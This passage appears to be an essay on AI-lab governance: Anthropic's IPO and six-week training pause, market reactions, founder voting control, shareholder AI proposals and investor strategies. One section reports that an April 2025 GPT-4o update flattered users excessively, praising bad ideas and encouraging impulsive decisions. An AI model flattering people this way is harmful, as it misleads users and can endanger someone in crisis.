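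Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one.

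These steps involve enough sacrifice to count against the simplest version of the argument, that a newly listed company stops taking precautions investors might dislike. Moving so many engineers away from building models is perhaps the clearest evidence, since giving up a hundred people's work is harder than announcing a delay.

Anthropic may also have had other motives for the delay. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company needs to recruit people who care about such criticism. Amodei was also asking for laws that would bind his competitors, and a voluntary delay makes that request more credible. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wants limits on training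 and deployment when models pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The delay is limited evidence of how Anthropic responds to pressure for returns, because of its timing. Anthropic had just raised more money than any other company ever had in an IPO, and it announced the delay after investors had paid. The test would be harder if Anthropic were short of cash, its share price had been falling for months, and a rival had a better model.

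### Six weeks, or two to three days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the model probably slightly underestimates the postponement.

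The figures differ so much because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the wait, then use the better methods when the training run starts. The 14-day wait may have a larger effect if the company keeps applying it to each new model. Lifland's group expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. All these estimates come from a model of how AI will develop, and the group says the model's results are highly uncertain.

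Both Amodei and Lifland could be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's loss from the delay and Lifland the world's gain. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead and give everyone else a few more days. That gain is too small to justify the loss, which supports the S-1's position that pacing works best when everyone does it.

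The six-week delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, not to buy time. Better security might stop a thief from copying the model, and better alignment might prevent an accident. Estimates of when dangerous capabilities will arrive don't include either benefit. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know what the company achieved during those six weeks. The company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

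### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed up 15.86%, at $106.45. That added $190 billion to the company's value, as 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reported. Investors clearly didn't sell in a panic over the delay. It is tempting to conclude that they liked it, but several other things happened on the same day:

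- The Nasdaq index gained 1.45%, and many AI shares rose with it.
- Some investors were probably buying because Anthropic's shares had looked cheap after falling below the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes that they had also risen on the previous trading day.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies jumped.

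Alphabet's shares rose 7.4% that day. Its stake in Anthropic gained about $25 billion, or 0.7% of Alphabet's value, so most of the rise in Alphabet's shares must have had another cause, which may also have raised Anthropic's value.

The encryption news makes it harder to argue that the market was rewarding caution, because it suggested that Anthropic's models were more powerful than investors had realised. Greater power is a reason to buy the shares as well as a reason to be careful with the models. The story was still affecting the market on 3 December, when Anthropic's shares reached another record. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use.

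A simple calculation shows how little anyone could have learned from the price. Suppose the delay pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and changes nothing else. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company loses

1 − 1.1^(−6/52) ≈ 1.1%

of its value. On the previous day's closing price, that is about $13 billion, or $1 a share. The shares had fallen 6% before the market opened on the day after the listing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), well before anybody had heard of a delay. A change of 1% would be invisible among movements of that size.

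Investors might expect a larger loss if customers left for good while waiting. The price reaction makes it unlikely that many shareholders feared this. But it doesn't show what shareholders would do if Anthropic held back a finished model for a year, the kind of decision where the founders' control was meant to matter.

### A release that OpenAI did not hold back

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users had seemed to like the new version in trials.

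OpenAI's update flattered people excessively. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. The company began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had been wrong to put users' reactions ahead of testers' doubts.

OpenAI was a private company controlled by a nonprofit, and its investors had no vote. Its wish to please users was apparently enough for it to release the update despite a warning from testers. There is no evidence that investors influenced the decision. The testers had described a feeling rather than a measured danger, so their warning was much weaker than those a safety committee might one day receive. The case also can't show whether public shareholders would have made things worse. A fall in the share price might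 have led OpenAI to withdraw the update sooner.

OpenAI promised afterwards to block a launch over such concerns even when user trials look good. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it keeps that promise, because they seldom hear about releases a company decides against.

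## What outside shareholders can do about safety

An outside shareholder who thinks a developer is careless about safety has five main options:

- Vote on directors, executive pay and other questions at the annual meeting. Where founders hold most of the votes, outsiders can embarrass a board this way but can't replace it.
- File a proposal, a short resolution for all shareholders to vote on. Most ask for a report, and even one that wins is usually only advice. Founders with a majority can defeat any of them.
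- Talk to management in private. Anyone important enough to get a meeting can do this, but managers are free to ignore what they hear.
- Sue the company or its directors. A court can overrule founders, though only if somebody broke the law.
- Sell the shares. Founders can't prevent a sale, but the buyer may care less about safety than the seller did.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

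| Company | Founders | Share of votes | Share of all stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | about 13% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | under 20% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% | nearly half |

The voting figures come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of Alphabet's filings. All three companies have a class of shares with ten votes each. Anthropic's founders get their 50.1% from a single special share instead.

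Founder control is weakest at Alphabet, where Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. If they disagreed, other shareholders would decide the outcome, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk each have enough votes to decide alone.

Musk has a second layer of protection. SpaceX's high-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors as long as even one Class B share exists, and only Class B holders can remove him from the board or as chief executive. The Council of Institutional Investors, or CII (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected to this arrangement in a letter to the company.

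Most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet want to end founder control. Proposals to give every share one vote received 26.5% support at Meta and 31.1% at Alphabet in 2026, but would have received about 85% and 79% without the founders' votes. The Meta director John Elkann would have had only 44.6% support without Zuckerberg's votes, according to the blog post *Meta AGM Results*. He would still have kept his seat, because he had no opponent.

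### SpaceX's limits on proposals and suits

Under the SEC's usual rule, someone who has held $2,000 of a company's stock for three years can file a shareholder proposal. To file one at SpaceX, shareholders must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price.

Outside shareholders must also solicit holders of 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds less than 18% combined, so they would have to solicit him. Soliciting him alone seems to be enough, so the real obstacle is the 3% requirement.

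SpaceX requires the same 3% for a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Fortune (2026) reported that officials from New York and California had objected to this rule. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

A shareholder can still sue over their own losses, but SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all such cases to the Texas Business Court. If a court makes a final ruling against transferring a case there, the case goes to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. The bylaws also rule out juries and class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. That probably matters most to small investors, because someone who lost $2,000 can't sensibly pay for a securities lawsuit alone. SpaceX itself warns that a small claim could cost more than the shareholder might recover.

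Companies could not easily have gone public on these terms before September 2025, when the SEC said it would no longer delay an offering because the company required investors to arbitrate disputes. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that courts have yet to decide whether buying shares counts as consent to such terms, or whether a ban on class actions is valid outside arbitration. Delaware forbids its companies to require arbitration of internal disputes, so Anthropic, a Delaware company, could not simply copy the arrangement.

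An investor quoted in The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026) said that SpaceX "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". This is only a slight exaggeration. A few of the largest fund managers might together reach 3%, but they rarely file proposals or sue.

### What the AI proposals asked for

The table shows the main AI proposals of 2026. The last column estimates support among everyone except the founders, on the assumption that the founders voted all their shares against. If a proposal gets a fraction s of the votes cast, and the founders cast a fraction b, the outside support is

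s / (1 − b)

Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes at Meta's meeting, more than his 60.8% of the total, because many other shareholders didn't vote.

| Proposal in 2026 | Votes for | Outside the founders' block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 31% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 9% |
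| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used to train AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta: assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Amazon: report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | 18.4% | no founder majority |

The Meta figures come from the official count in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts outside support for the data proposal at 37.6% because it excludes all Class B shares, including some that don't belong to Page or Brin.

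The data proposal did about as well in 2025, with 12.4% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta, so support among outside shareholders was probably close to a third again. The Amazon proposal won 20.1% that year. Microsoft has no founder with special votes, and a similar data proposal there won about 36% in December 2024, which suggests the estimates for Alphabet and Meta are realistic. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well the company prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights.

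Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. A proposal for a workers' council on AI at Amazon got almost no votes.

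The shareholders who filed the proposals at Alphabet and Meta did not ask either company to hold back a dangerous model, or even to report on the risk of a catastrophe. One reason may be that companies can exclude proposals about their "ordinary business", and a board could argue that a model's release date falls under this heading. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to a serious proposal on catastrophic risk.

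### Recent changes to the rules

The SEC has made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025, its staff gave companies more room to exclude proposals on social issues that matter little to their business. That November, the staff said they would stop reviewing most exclusions for the coming proxy season. A shareholder who thinks an exclusion is improper now usually has to go to court.

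Amazon's ballot shows the effect. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Meta didn't try to exclude any in 2026.

Founders' votes can also stop a proposal from coming back. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a company can exclude a repeated proposal if its latest support was below 5% after one recent vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three. Alphabet could probably exclude the data proposal in 2027, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that it can return then. The proposal has had two votes and won only about 12% in the second, even though almost a third of the outside vote supported it.

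Anthropic's new shareholders will also have to wait before they can file a proposal. The shortest holding period the SEC allows is one year, for investors with at least $25,000 of stock, so nobody who bought in the IPO can file before November 2027.

### Private talks and lawsuits

Meta says its latest round of talks included more than 50 shareholders, who together owned about 40% of its stock. AI was one of the main subjects. Outsiders can't tell what these meetings changed. The best-known study of such talks, *Active Ownership* (2015) by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, followed one large fund manager's 2,152 attempts to influence American companies on environmental, social and governance issues. About 18% succeeded. Unlike Meta, most of those companies had no controlling founder, so the success rate at Meta may well be lower.

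Large funds have also become more cautious. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that holders of more than 5% of a company might have to disclose much more if they pressed it to change, for instance by threatening to vote against directors. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, briefly suspended their meetings with companies.

Shareholders can win changes through a lawsuit that they can't win through votes. Two Michigan pension funds led a derivative suit against Alphabet's leaders over the company's antitrust troubles. Alphabet settled in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) confirms that the committee began work in October 2025, and the board later cited the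 committee as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight.

The founders' majority didn't protect Alphabet from this suit, but SpaceX's 3% rule would have. The case also depended on years of legal trouble that had already cost Alphabet a great deal. A shareholder worried about a disaster that hasn't happened has much less evidence to show a judge. Anthropic's shareholders can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit, though such a case would be hard to win.

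### The universal owner

A universal owner is an investor whose holdings are so broad that they amount to a slice of the whole economy. Large pension funds come close, and so do people who own a broad index fund, many of whom never chose to invest in AI. If one company makes money by damaging others, a universal owner gains on its shares in that company but loses on its other holdings. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000).

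Suppose a developer makes up 3% of a portfolio. A risky release would add 10% to the developer's value but cost the other holdings 0.5% of theirs:

- The gain is 3% × 10% = 0.30% of the portfolio.
- The loss is 97% × 0.5% = 0.485% of the portfolio.

Consider a developer worth $1.5 trillion in a $50 trillion market. If a release adds $150 billion to the developer's value and takes about $243 billion from the rest of the market, an investor who holds the whole market would lose 0.185% overall, and so should oppose the release on purely financial grounds.

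In general, if the developer is a fraction w of the portfolio, gains g and costs the other holdings h, the owner should oppose the release when

(1 − w) × h > w × g

With these figures, anyone with less than about 4.8% of their portfolio in the developer should oppose the release, and anyone with more should support it. Founders have nearly all their wealth in one company, so they can disagree with pension funds about a release even if both agree on every fact about the model and care only about money.

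Under the Court of Chancery's ruling in the Meta case, directors don't have to take the universal owner's side.

### Objections to the universal owner argument

The other holdings might gain from the release, because a broad index fund also owns Nvidia, Amazon and thousands of companies that might use the new model. If the release added 0.1% to the value of these holdings on average, the whole portfolio would gain about 0.40%, and the universal owner should favour the release.

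The harm is also very hard to measure. If a disaster would halve the value of everything else in the portfolio, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 0.5%, which is enough to justify opposing the release. A 0.5% chance is an expected loss of 0.25%, which isn't enough. No existing test of a model can distinguish between those two probabilities. The calculation also leaves out harm that doesn't affect share prices, such as deaths in places where the portfolio has few investments.

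Even a fund manager who was sure of the figures would have little reason to act, for reasons Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst explained in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). If a manager runs $1 trillion for an annual fee of 0.05%, preventing the release would save the manager's clients $1.85 billion but add only about $925,000 a year to the manager's fees. Rival managers' clients would benefit just as much, even if their own managers did nothing. Managers may also be reluctant to oppose companies whose pension plans they want to run.

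US law further limits pension trustees by requiring them to act solely in their savers' interest. The universal owner argument should be compatible with this duty because it is about savers' returns, but trustees would need evidence that a precaution protects the portfolio. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence its staff pension plan. The judge later awarded no damages, but the ruling gives trustees a reason to be careful.

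### Whether refusing to buy changes anything

Shareholders' money reaches a developer only when the developer sells new shares. Most of the money that investors paid for Anthropic stock at $83 in the IPO went to Anthropic, but those who bought on the exchange the next day paid other investors.

Even in the IPO, one person's refusal to buy shares made almost no difference, because orders far exceeded supply and someone else would have bought them. A refusal matters more in a private funding round with a few large investors, as OpenAI found in the autumn of 2026.

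Trades between investors can still affect a developer through its share price. If enough people refuse to own a company's shares, the remaining investors have to hold more of them than they would like, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. The return investors require is the company's cost of capital, and raising it makes new projects harder to justify.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market, their model implies that the cost of capital rises by roughly

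premium × f / (1 − f) × w × (1 − ρ²)

Here the premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, f is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to own the shunned shares, w is the shunned shares' fraction of the market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. The effect is small when this correlation is high, because other shares are close substitutes.

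Suppose the premium is 6%, investors with a fifth of all wealth refuse to own a developer that makes up 2% of the market, and the correlation is 0.6. The developer's cost of capital rises by

6% × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.64 ≈ 0.02%

which is far too little to change a decision about a data centre. If the shares were three times as volatile as the market, the effect would be nine times as large, but still under 0.2%. Berk and van Binsbergen put the actual effect of socially conscious investing at less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They calculated that such investors would need more than 80% of all wealth to raise the cost of capital by one point.

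Their model may understate the effect because it assumes that other investors readily buy whatever the objectors sell. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen argue that investors are much less flexible, so money moving into or out of the stock market as a whole changes prices a great deal. A public refusal to invest by a famous university or pension fund could also deter recruits, which might hurt a developer more than a slightly lower share price.

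### Voice against exit

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares with voting them. In its model, companies can pay to stop polluting, and some investors care at least a little about the harm to others. When those investors sell, selfish investors buy the cheaper shares and undo much of the effect. A diversified shareholder loses very little money by voting for a cleaner company, so even a mild concern for others is reason enough to do it. If most investors have such a concern, voting produces the best outcome for society and selling generally doesn't. If most are selfish, selling does more good than voting, though usually not enough to reach that outcome.

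The result depends on shareholders being able to win a vote. At Meta, a proposal supported by every outside shareholder would still fail. The model therefore gives a good reason to keep shares in Microsoft or Amazon and vote them, but a much weaker one to keep shares in Meta or SpaceX. It also suggests that investors who care about safety should push hardest for voting rights before a company lists, when the founders still need their money. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, so investors often have not insisted on equal voting rights.

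### Owning AI shares in order to give more

Some donors have a different reason to hold AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise, and money for safety research may be especially useful then. Brigitte Roth Tran made the general argument, often called mission hedging, in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, which considers whether a charity should invest in companies whose activities it opposes.

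Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. A donor can keep $1 million in a fund worth the same either way, or buy AI shares that will be worth $1.8 million if progress is fast and $200,000 if it is slow. Both options are worth $1 million on average. The table shows how much good the donor does on average under each option, where one unit is the good done by giving $1 million when progress is slow.

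| Value of a dollar if progress is fast | Ordinary fund | AI shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as much as if it is slow | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Half as much as if it is slow | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The case for the hedge depends on whether a dollar does more good when AI advances quickly. It might do less, because research takes years and fast progress could leave too little time for it. Many other donors would also be rich if AI advanced quickly. If even a small part of the stock that Anthropic's founders have pledged goes to AI safety, researchers may be short of time and talent rather than money. A donor who expects this should give sooner, or hold investments that do well when AI disappoints.

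Holding the shares also creates a conflict of interest. A donor with a large stake gains when a developer avoids a costly rule, and might drift toward funding research that developers find convenient. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. His investment provided new capital, so it helped to build the company as well as giving him a stake in it. Such a stake can matter even if he acts in good faith, because people who depend on his grants may hesitate to criticise the company.

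A donor who owns AI shares can reduce the conflict of interest by disclosing them and letting someone without a stake choose the grants. Neither step helps much if a person contributes mainly through advice, such as a researcher who testifies about AI laws. If that researcher owns $50,000 in AI shares, the possible extra donations are small, and the damage to the researcher's credibility could easily outweigh them.
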